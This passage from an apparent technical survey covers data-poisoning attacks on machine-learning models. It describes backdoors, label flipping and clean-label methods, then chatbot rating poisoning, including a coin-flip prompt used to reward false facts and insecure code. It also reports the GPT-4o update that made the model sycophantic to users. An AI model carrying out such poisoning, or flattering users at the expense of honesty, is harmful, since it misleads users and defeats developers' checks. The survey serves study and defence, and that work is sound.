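For an error below 10%, the attacker's share has to stay under 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. For an error below 1%, it has to stay under 0.99%.

The proof sets up two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose the correct rule is either A or B. Both rules label the inputs $v$ positive and $x$ negative, but A labels $u$ positive and $w$ negative, while B does the opposite.

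- If A is correct, the learner gets 1,000 genuine positive examples, of which 900 are $v$ and 100 are $u$. The attacker adds 100 copies of $w$, falsely labelled positive.
- If B is correct, the genuine positive examples are 900 copies of $v$ and 100 of $w$. The attacker adds 100 copies of $u$, falsely labelled positive.

Either way, the learner sees 900 copies of $v$, 100 of $u$ and 100 of $w$. The attacker does the same with the negative examples. The learner can only guess between A and B, and a wrong guess means an error of 10%. The attacker supplied 100 of 1,100 examples, which is exactly $e/(1+e)$ for $e = 0.1$. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the two situations always produce the same mixture.

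The limit is much lower than for random label errors, which some learners can tolerate at rates close to one half. It is lower still for a learner that sees only positive examples. If such a learner has to work out which combination of 20 yes-or-no features defines a class, with the same 10% target error, the limit falls from 9.1% to about 0.5%.

Some protection is possible below the limit. Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can keep its error below $e$ by choosing a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible, provided the attacker's share is under $e/4$ and there are enough examples. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing, though. Closer to the limit, the learner needs more data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the minimum number of examples as being on the order of

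$$\frac{e}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the attacker's share and the limit, and $d$ measures how complex the possible rules are. Halving the distance quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

These are worst-case results, and a learner may do much better on real data than on the four inputs in the proof. They also concern the error over all inputs, so a poison rate far below the limit does not protect against an attacker who only wants to change how the classifier labels 30 faded signs.

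### The attacker's problem

The attack on logistic regression described earlier, where the attacker has to solve the developer's training problem as part of their own, is one case of a general problem. With clean data $D$, poisoned examples $D_p$ and model parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\max_{D_p}\; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

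The function $A$ measures how well the attack achieves its goal. In an availability attack, it is the trained model's loss on clean test data. In a targeted attack, it increases with the model's confidence in the attacker's label for the target. For a backdoor, it can combine the attack success rate with clean accuracy. The inner loss includes any regularisation, so the best poisoned examples also depend on how the model is regularised.

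The poisoned examples affect $A$ only through the finished model, so to work out exactly how one pixel in one poisoned image matters, the attacker would have to trace its effect through every step of training. This is manageable for some simple models. Cinà and colleagues describe an early attack on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. The attack used calculus to find how the trained boundary shifts when a training point moves, then repeatedly moved the point in whichever direction most increased the error.

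A deep network may take many thousands of steps to train, and the result also depends on random starting values and the order of the batches. Tracing the effects of a change in the training data through all of this takes too much computation. Labels pose a different problem because an attacker can't change them gradually. There are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 1,000, and Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best set to flip is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

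Attackers therefore solve an easier problem and hope that the solution also works in full training. One approach assumes that only the network's last layer learns from the poisoned data. Another considers a single training step. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) introduced gradient matching, in which the attacker slightly alters training images until a step on them would move the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on the target image with the wrong label. If enough steps move the parameters that way, the finished model should misclassify the target, even though it never trained on that image.

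The running times of these shortcuts vary a lot. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed three methods on one graphics card. Two took 40 and 100 seconds per attack, and the third took more than an hour.

### Changing only the labels

The earliest label-flipping attacks were on spam filters and other models that choose between two classes, according to *BadLabel* (2023). *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that flipped labels can also plant a backdoor in a deep network, even though the attacker never alters an image and so no training image contains the trigger.

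The FLIP method has three steps. The attacker first privately trains a backdoored model on images that contain the trigger, saving copies of the model during training. The attacker then searches for labels that would make a training step on clean images change the model's parameters almost exactly as a step on the triggered images did. Finally, the attacker flips the labels of the images for which the search most strongly favoured a wrong class.

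On CIFAR-10, FLIP achieved a 99.4% attack success rate on pictures of trucks overlaid with a faint wave pattern by flipping 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%). Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. When the trigger was small patches in the corners, 300 flips were enough for 95% success, but when it was three altered pixels, 1,000 flips achieved only 21%. Relabelling random trucks took about ten times as many flips as FLIP.

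The attacker does not need to know the exact model. With 1,500 flips, labels designed for one network had a 98% success rate on a larger network of the same family. On a large pretrained vision transformer, where training changed only the last layer, the rate was 40%. Knowing the training images matters more, and the attack weakened as the attacker knew a smaller share of them. FLIP also picks the most useful labels to flip from the whole dataset, and it was much weaker when the images were chosen at random. A crowdworker labels only the images they are given, so they would probably do worse than these figures suggest unless many workers cooperated.

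Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Researchers had regarded this as a defence because ordinary backdoors mostly fail to transfer to the student. In Jha and colleagues' test, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% in the teacher to 0.2% in the student. But a version of FLIP that adjusts the teacher's outputs directly got the backdoor into the student.

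### Backdoors from added examples

An attacker who controls both images and labels can plant a backdoor without solving an optimisation problem. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) copied some training images, added a trigger to the copies and gave them the attacker's chosen label. In the first experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern, in the bottom right corner of an MNIST digit. That corner was always dark in the original images, so no clean example contradicted the link between the trigger and the false label.

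They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The model gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Poisoning 10% of the training set was enough for the attack to work.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored models classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who checked each class separately could have noticed this drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on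 a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor partly survived when the model was retrained on clean data to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without the backdoor.

The attacker in *BadNets* is a company that trains the model for someone else or a person who uploads a finished model for others to download. This attacker can change the training settings as well as the data, and some of the MNIST tests required a different step size or batch size for training to work. The experiments therefore don't show that someone who only contributes data could do the same.

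*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a weaker attacker, who adds a few examples to the training set of a face recognition system and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Five poisoned examples among about 600,000 were enough to make the system recognise variations of one particular image as someone else. Making a pattern work as a trigger on many different images, with a success rate above 90%, took about 50 poisoned examples, or roughly 0.008% of the training set. The trigger could be a physical object, such as a pair of reading glasses. The attacker still has to get falsely labelled faces into the dataset, and Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on the team that collects the data.

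### Clean-label attacks

For attackers who can't choose labels, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a method called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake one particular photo of an aeroplane for a frog. The attacker takes a picture of a frog, $x_b$, and alters it slightly to get a poisoned picture $x_p$:

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\rVert^2 + c\,\lVert x - x_b\rVert^2$$

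Here $x_t$ is the aeroplane photo, and $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, before the last layer picks a class. The first term brings the poisoned picture's features close to the aeroplane's. The second term, weighted by $c$, keeps the picture looking like the original frog, so a person who checks it will correctly label it "frog".

A clean model would classify the poisoned picture as an aeroplane because of its features. Training on the picture with the label "frog" moves the boundary between the classes until the picture falls on the frog side. The aeroplane photo has almost the same features and is not in the training set, so nothing keeps it on the aeroplane side, and the model classifies it as a frog too.

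This works reliably only if the attacker knows $\phi$. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that different networks give the same image different features. It proposes the convex polytope attack, which uses several poisoned images whose features surround the target's, designed against more than one network at a time. Gradient matching drops the assumption that most of the network stays fixed. Geiping reports that it was the first poisoning method to cause a targeted mistake in a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

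*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes a defence that compares each training image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poisoned frog image has mostly aeroplanes as neighbours, so the check can flag it even though its label looks right to a person.

### Poisoning data that has no labels

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels only a small part of the training set, often because labelling is expensive. The model predicts labels for the rest and trains on its own predictions. An attacker can influence those predictions. For example, the attacker might add unlabelled pictures that change gradually from a labelled frog into the target aeroplane. The model predicts "frog" for the first few, trains on that label, and may then extend it along the series to the aeroplane.

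*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that attackers needed to control only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, while clean-label attacks with the same goal needed 1% of a labelled dataset. Unlabelled data is also easier to reach, because developers use it to avoid having people look at every item. The paper found that existing poisoning defences were poorly suited to semi-supervised learning.

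### How well the attacks hold up in realistic tests

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues questioned whether published success rates applied outside the laboratory. They rebuilt four attacks: feature collision, convex polytope and two clean-label backdoors. Under conditions like those in the original papers, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

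Many of these changes were ordinary practice. When the victim augmented the training images with random flips and crops, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 19%. When the attacker did not know the victim's network, both rates fell below 20%. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time if the victim's system saw a mirror image of the target photo. This matters for attacks in the physical world, where a camera rarely sees an object from exactly the same angle twice.

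They also found problems with the original experiments. Some papers tested only one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, though success varied greatly between pairs. Some "clean-label" images were so distorted that a person could not have recognised them. In some fine-tuning tests, the network had already been trained on a clean version of the same dataset, unlike in most real fine-tuning.

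To allow fair comparisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark with random targets and small, fixed limits on how much an image could change. The attacker poisoned 1% of the data. In the fine-tuning tests, only the last layer trained on it. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Conditions like the original paper's | Fine-tuning, network known | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
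|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not rebuilt | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not rebuilt | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The last two attacks were new at the time, and they show that some of the poor results were not inherent to clean-label poisoning. Bullseye polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, worked well when the attacker knew the network. Gradient matching did far better than the others in training from scratch. But no attack in the table exceeded 10% in fine-tuning when the attacker didn't know the network.

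The benchmark leaves out attacks that combine a visible trigger with a false label, such as those by Gu et al. and Chen et al. The criticism about unknown networks applies less to these attacks, since Chen et al. tested theirs without any knowledge of the model. An attacker who can supply false labels generally needs to know much less about the victim than one whose labels have to look correct.

Later work answered part of the challenge. In a version of their paper dated September 2026, Xu and colleagues used attacks from the same benchmark but looked at individual targets. They poisoned 1% of the training set using gradient matching, trying to make the network misclassify each of 100 aeroplane photos from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, even though the network was trained from scratch. In 59% of cases the attack worked on all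 eight trained models, while in 17% it worked less than 40% of the time.

Some of this variation is explained by how easily a clean model recognises the target. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and counted how often each one classified an image correctly over the course of training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes that the models classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on those they classified correctly least often. Attacks on photos of dogs nearly always worked when 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. With 50 poisoned images, they worked 26% of the time on the easily recognised dogs and 66% on the others. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, possibly because there were too few images per class for the models to learn well.

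The 79% is much higher than the benchmark's 26% for the same method, but the attacker's knowledge differed between the two tests. The benchmark's figure is an average over three types of network, only one of which the attacker had seen. Xu and colleagues assumed a worst case in which the attacker knows the clean training data, the network type, the training procedure and the target image. They acknowledge that success drops severely when the attacker has to work with a stand-in model. Training from scratch therefore no longer does much to stop a well-informed attacker, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network is still much less likely to succeed.

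Defenders can also use these results to set priorities. A developer can find the images that clean models classify inconsistently, without running any attack, and check them by hand or compare several models' predictions on them. This takes fewer resources than protecting everything equally, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that training separate models on separate parts of the data can.

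Six years after the benchmark appeared, no newer common test has clearly replaced it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists the lack of standard benchmarks across tasks as a gap in the field. New studies still often use small datasets and simple models. For instance, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests label flipping and backdoors on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, with three classifiers much simpler than a deep network.

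Tests of defences have the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a harder and more realistic dataset than CIFAR-10. Few considered clean-label attacks.

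## Chatbot ratings: what one user's thumbs-up can change

A user who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer labels it but can't change its words. In experiments on small models, raters got around this limit by writing prompts that made the model produce the false statement they wanted to reward. Whether this would work on a commercial chatbot depends partly on what the company does with the ratings.

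### Which companies train on chats and ratings

OpenAI may train its models on what people write in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers or developers who use its programming interface unless they opt in.

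Anthropic uses consumer chats to improve its models if the user allows it. When a user rates an answer, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback. This protects privacy but makes it harder to notice that hundreds of ratings came from one account, unless an anonymous identifier replaces the ID.

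These policies set out what the companies may do, but not how a rating enters training. Meta has published more detail about one product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, which Meta refined partly on real users' conversations. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a "love" emoji or a further message within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

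Meta used only two of these predictors, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and only to help choose fine-tuning examples. It chose them by rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and Meta adds the best one to the training set if its score is high enough. A thumbs-up helps train a predictor that influences the choice among newly written answers, but it doesn't add the rated answer to the training set, so an attacker would have to shift the predictor first. Nie and colleagues regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

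Meta's pipeline also discards prompts that closely resemble others and lets no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations. Meta did this for variety, but it would probably also thin out a few hundred near-identical prompts from an attacker. An attacker who knew about the filtering could reword each prompt.

None of the three companies says how many user ratings go into a training run or how much weight they carry, so an outsider can't work out the poison rate that one determined user could reach.

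### A shift with no attacker

Ratings can push a deployed model in a bad direction even when everyone rates honestly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

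In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how its April update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

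A toy calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$0.8 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.4w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.4. The main signal still favours honesty exactly as it did before, but it no longer decides which answer wins.

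It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

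OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had also used as a reward, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-up would tend to do well. Kaspersky's spam test had a similar weakness. Some expert testers said GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. It has since promised to add such tests and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

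Later data from another company also suggest that honest ratings can reward harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, often with signs of regret in the same conversation.

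Each rating in that study covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also had a standard preference model (another name for a reward model) pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. This did not change the rate of problematic answers much. So a model trained on more carefully collected judgements doesn't necessarily pick up all the bias in raw ratings.

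### Getting the model to write the false answer

In the GPT-4o case, millions of users were rating answers that the model already tended to give. An attacker who wants to teach a chatbot something new has a harder job, because the model has to produce the false statement before the attacker can upvote it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues solved this in *LLM Hypnosis* with a prompt that gives the model a true statement and a false one, and tells it to flip a coin and reply with one of them.

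In one experiment, the false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and the true one was that it is not a recognised species. The attacker presses thumbs-up whenever the model gives the false statement, and can also press thumbs-down when it gives the true one. If the company later trains on these ratings, the model may become more likely to describe the wag as a real animal when an ordinary user asks about it without mentioning a coin.

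The same parameters produce the model's answers to coin-flip prompts and plain questions, so training on one can change the other. It might not, because the model could learn from the ratings only to answer "heads" when someone asks it to flip a coin. The researchers also tried adding the plain question, "What is a wag?", to the end of the coin-flip prompt. They suspect that repeatedly training the model on the question next to the approved statement strengthens the connection between them.

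The researchers first checked that models would follow the coin-flip instruction. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the false statement 47% of the time. Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, included it word for word in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it.

### The KTO and DPO losses

The main experiments trained Zephyr with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data because users normally see and rate one answer at a time. A smaller experiment used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Neither method needs a separate reward model.

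Both compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the comparison is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen copy does. If training has made the answer more likely, $r_\theta$ is positive. The KTO loss is

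$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user rated } y \text{ up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the user rated } y \text{ down}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the rated answers. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The number $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy, and training treats it as fixed at each step. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down count, and $\lambda_y$ stands for whichever applies. The hyperparameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in $r_\theta$. The loss falls as answers with a thumbs-up become more likely and answers with a thumbs-down become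 less likely, but it levels off once an answer's probability has moved far.

For DPO, let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and it falls as that gap widens in favour of the preferred one. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the preferred answer more likely, making the other one less likely, or both.

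### Why an even chance gives the largest push

A model with only two possible answers shows why a coin flip helps the attacker. Suppose it gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$, and training adjusts a single number $\theta$, the log-odds of the false answer:

$$\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $\theta$ rises slightly, the logarithms of the two probabilities change at the rates

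$$\frac{d\log p}{d\theta} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{d\log(1-p)}{d\theta} = -p$$

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both 0. The slope of $\sigma$ at that point is 1/4. With the KTO weights set to 1, a thumbs-up on the false answer pushes $\theta$ up by an amount proportional to $\frac{\beta}{4}(1-p)$. But the attacker can press thumbs-up only when the model gives the false answer, which happens in a share $p$ of attempts. The average push for each prompt sent is therefore proportional to

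$$p \times \frac{\beta}{4}(1-p) = \frac{\beta}{4}\,p(1-p)$$

Pressing thumbs-down on the true answer adds the same amount again, because that answer appears in a fraction $1-p$ of attempts and each thumbs-down raises $\theta$ by $\frac{\beta}{4}p$.

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals 0.25. At 68%, Zephyr's rate, it is 0.22, so a somewhat unfair coin is nearly as useful to the attacker as a fair one. At 1% it is about 0.01, or 1/25 of the maximum. It is equally small at 99%, where the rate can hardly rise any further. Without the coin flip, a model might describe the wag in the attacker's words once in a million attempts, and the attacker could wait months for a response to rate.

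The result for DPO has the same form. The attacker needs a pair with one false and one true answer, and two independent answers to the same prompt form such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. The difference between $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ is $\theta$, so each such pair changes $\theta$ by an amount proportional to $\beta/2$, whatever $p$ is. The average change per pair of answers is therefore proportional to $\beta p(1-p)$.

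This calculation is based on the number of prompts an attacker has to send. If the number of thumbs-up on false answers is fixed instead, each one pushes by $1-p$, which is greatest for rare answers. So a rare answer is easy to reinforce once the model has given it, and the coin flip mainly helps the attacker collect enough of them. One person using only thumbs-up could collect 200 false answers from a model that gives them 47% of the time by sending about 430 prompts.

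### What the experiments found

Hillel and colleagues usually trained on 2,000 rated examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest simulated ordinary user feedback. A script assembled the training sets with the ratings already fixed, so the researchers tested the coin flip and the training separately. In the two-answer test, the trained model chose between the attacker's statement and a normal one. In the open-ended test, it answered a question freely, and another model judged whether the answer conveyed the attacker's claim.

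| What the attacker promoted | Method | Poisoned examples | Test | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, coin flip only | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two-answer | From 5% to 51% |
| Invented animal, coin flip and plain question | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two-answer | From 5% to 65% |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two-answer | From 34% to 81% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two-answer | Up to 53% |
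| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented facts and false news | KTO | 100 to 2,000, in sets of 1,000 to 5,000 | Open-ended | Model went back to its earlier answers |
| Invented facts, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two-answer | 11% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

The insecure code is the most worrying result. The attacker rewarded programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which lets someone on the same network read or change the traffic. After training, 60% of the model's solutions had this flaw. The code still works, so a user might not notice it. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the attack.

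The false financial news included a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The attack seemed to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, much as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They think the clean feedback did little to counter the attack because it covered other topics. A real chatbot's users would probably ask about the S&P 500 too, and some would press thumbs-down on a false answer.

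The two-answer results are weaker than they look. A model that picked at random would choose the attacker's statement half the time, so the 51% for the invented animal means the model went from usually rejecting the claim to having no clear preference. The 65% and 81% are above chance, but the model had chosen false financial headlines 34% of the time before the attack, which suggests it had learned little about the subject. The researchers think this noisy starting point makes their result conservative, but it may also have made the model easier to sway.

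The invented facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers. The researchers tried sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with up to 40% poisoned, and the model kept answering from what it had learned in pretraining. Only a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 had a visible effect, and no ordinary user could supply half of a company's ratings. Even in that test, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers.

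Starting odds help explain the difference between the two tests. Going from 5% to 51% multiplies the odds of an answer by about 20. If the model would describe a wag as an African animal in only one open-ended answer in 100,000, multiplying those odds by 20 makes it about one in 5,000, which few experiments would detect. Insecure code is much more likely to begin with because the model has seen plenty of it in pretraining. Hillel and colleagues likewise conclude that it is easier to shift a model between behaviours it already has than to introduce a new idea.

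The researchers also changed the training settings for the open-ended tests to keep the model from collapsing. They lowered the learning rate to a fifth of its value in the two-answer tests and went through the data three times. A developer whose chatbot has to write coherent text would presumably need settings closer to these, so the two-answer percentages may overstate what the same ratings would do in a product.

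DPO had a much smaller effect than KTO, although the paper describes their results as comparable. It is unclear from the wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced. The two-answer calculation above doesn't predict this, since DPO is at least as effective there. But a real model has a huge number of possible answers, and DPO can widen the gap between two of them without making the preferred one common. Suppose the false answer has a probability of 0.001% and the true one 90%. If training cuts the true answer to 9% and the rest goes to other answers, the false one becomes ten times more likely relative to the true one, but its probability is still 0.001%.

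*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a later experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers trained two models with DPO on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned to make text on a certain topic trigger negative remarks about AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they gave such answers to new prompts much less often. The researchers also suggest that this happens because DPO rewards a relative preference rather than the probability of the answer itself. Their attacker supplied complete pairs, which a chatbot user cannot do, so an attacker with only a rating button would probably find DPO at least as difficult to exploit.

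It is uncertain how far this carries over to a commercial chatbot. Zephyr is small by current standards, and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A hundred poisoned ratings among a million would be a poison rate of 0.01%, about a hundredth of the lowest rate for which the paper reports success. A company may also train a reward model first, as OpenAI and Meta do in different forms, instead of applying KTO directly to users' ratings. The false claim would then have to get a higher score from the reward model before it could affect the chatbot, which Hillel and colleagues didn't test.

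Their prompts would be easy to spot as written because each contains the rated answer word for word. A developer could leave such conversations out of training, but would also lose some honest ones in which people ask the model to repeat or correct a text. An attacker might respond with prompts that lead to the false answer less directly. Limits on each account would also help, but, as in spam filtering, they would be weaker against an attacker with many accounts. Release tests like the ones OpenAI promised after April 2025 can catch a broad change in tone, but they would catch a false claim about one topic only if a tester happened to ask about it.

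### Poisoning through prompts alone

An attacker may not need the rating button, because a developer may collect only prompts from users and have a reward model score the answers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, tested what an attacker could do by supplying only prompts. As with the quarantined emails in Kaspersky's test, the attacker has to find inputs that the system itself will label the way the attacker wants.

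Their attacker wants the model to write more toxic text whenever a prompt mentions a certain word, such as a politician's name. The attacker looks for prompts that contain the word and lead a model to give toxic answers that a reward model mistakenly scores highly. Training on these prompts then reinforces the toxic answers. To find such prompts, the researchers tested existing sentences on GPT-2, an older public model, and selected those that produced toxic answers with high rewards. They also started from a toxic sentence with a high reward and used an optimisation program to find a prefix that makes the model repeat it.

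Chen and colleagues used training sets of about 4,000 prompts in their main tests, so a poison rate of 1% meant about 40 prompts. They note that users contributed an average of about 38 prompts each to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and estimate that two to ten attackers would be enough. The table shows the average toxicity they measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters received prompts containing the trigger word.

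| Poison rate | Selected prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.138 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.169 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.168 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.203 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.204 | 0.217 |

The highest score in the table comes from the lowest poison rate. At that rate, optimised prompts made answers with the trigger more than three times as toxic as answers without it. Fifty times as much poison had a smaller effect, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The table also compares the poisoned models with the original model rather than with one given the same further training on clean prompts. Toxicity rose in most of the poisoned models even without the trigger, so the training itself may account for part of the increase.

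Tests on smaller models included that missing comparison, with mixed results. On trigger prompts, a 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.056 for toxicity after clean training on everyday dialogue, and 0.252 after training that included the optimised prompts. But randomly chosen sentences containing the trigger word also raised the score, to 0.130. With a different training set, the selected prompts left the model slightly less toxic than clean training did (0.189 against 0.200), while the optimised prompts raised the score to 0.346.

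The reward models in these tests were ready-made classifiers for toxicity or positive sentiment, which are probably easier to fool than a modern company's combination of reward signals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on the reward model making mistakes, and that commercial chatbots may refuse many of the prompts. As a defence, they suggest running high-scoring answers through several other reward models and removing from training any answer that one of them rates as harmful. This would not help with the false claim about the wag, an invented animal, because a toxicity classifier would not flag it.

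## Preference comparisons and example answers written by outsiders

A chatbot user who wants to reward a false answer first has to get the model to write it. People who supply whole training items have more control. An annotator who compares answers for a developer often writes the prompt too, and a contractor or a contributor to an open dataset may write the prompt, the answer and the label. In most experiments with such attackers, poisoning 0.5% to 5% of the data was enough to change the model. Later training sometimes weakened the effect and sometimes strengthened it.

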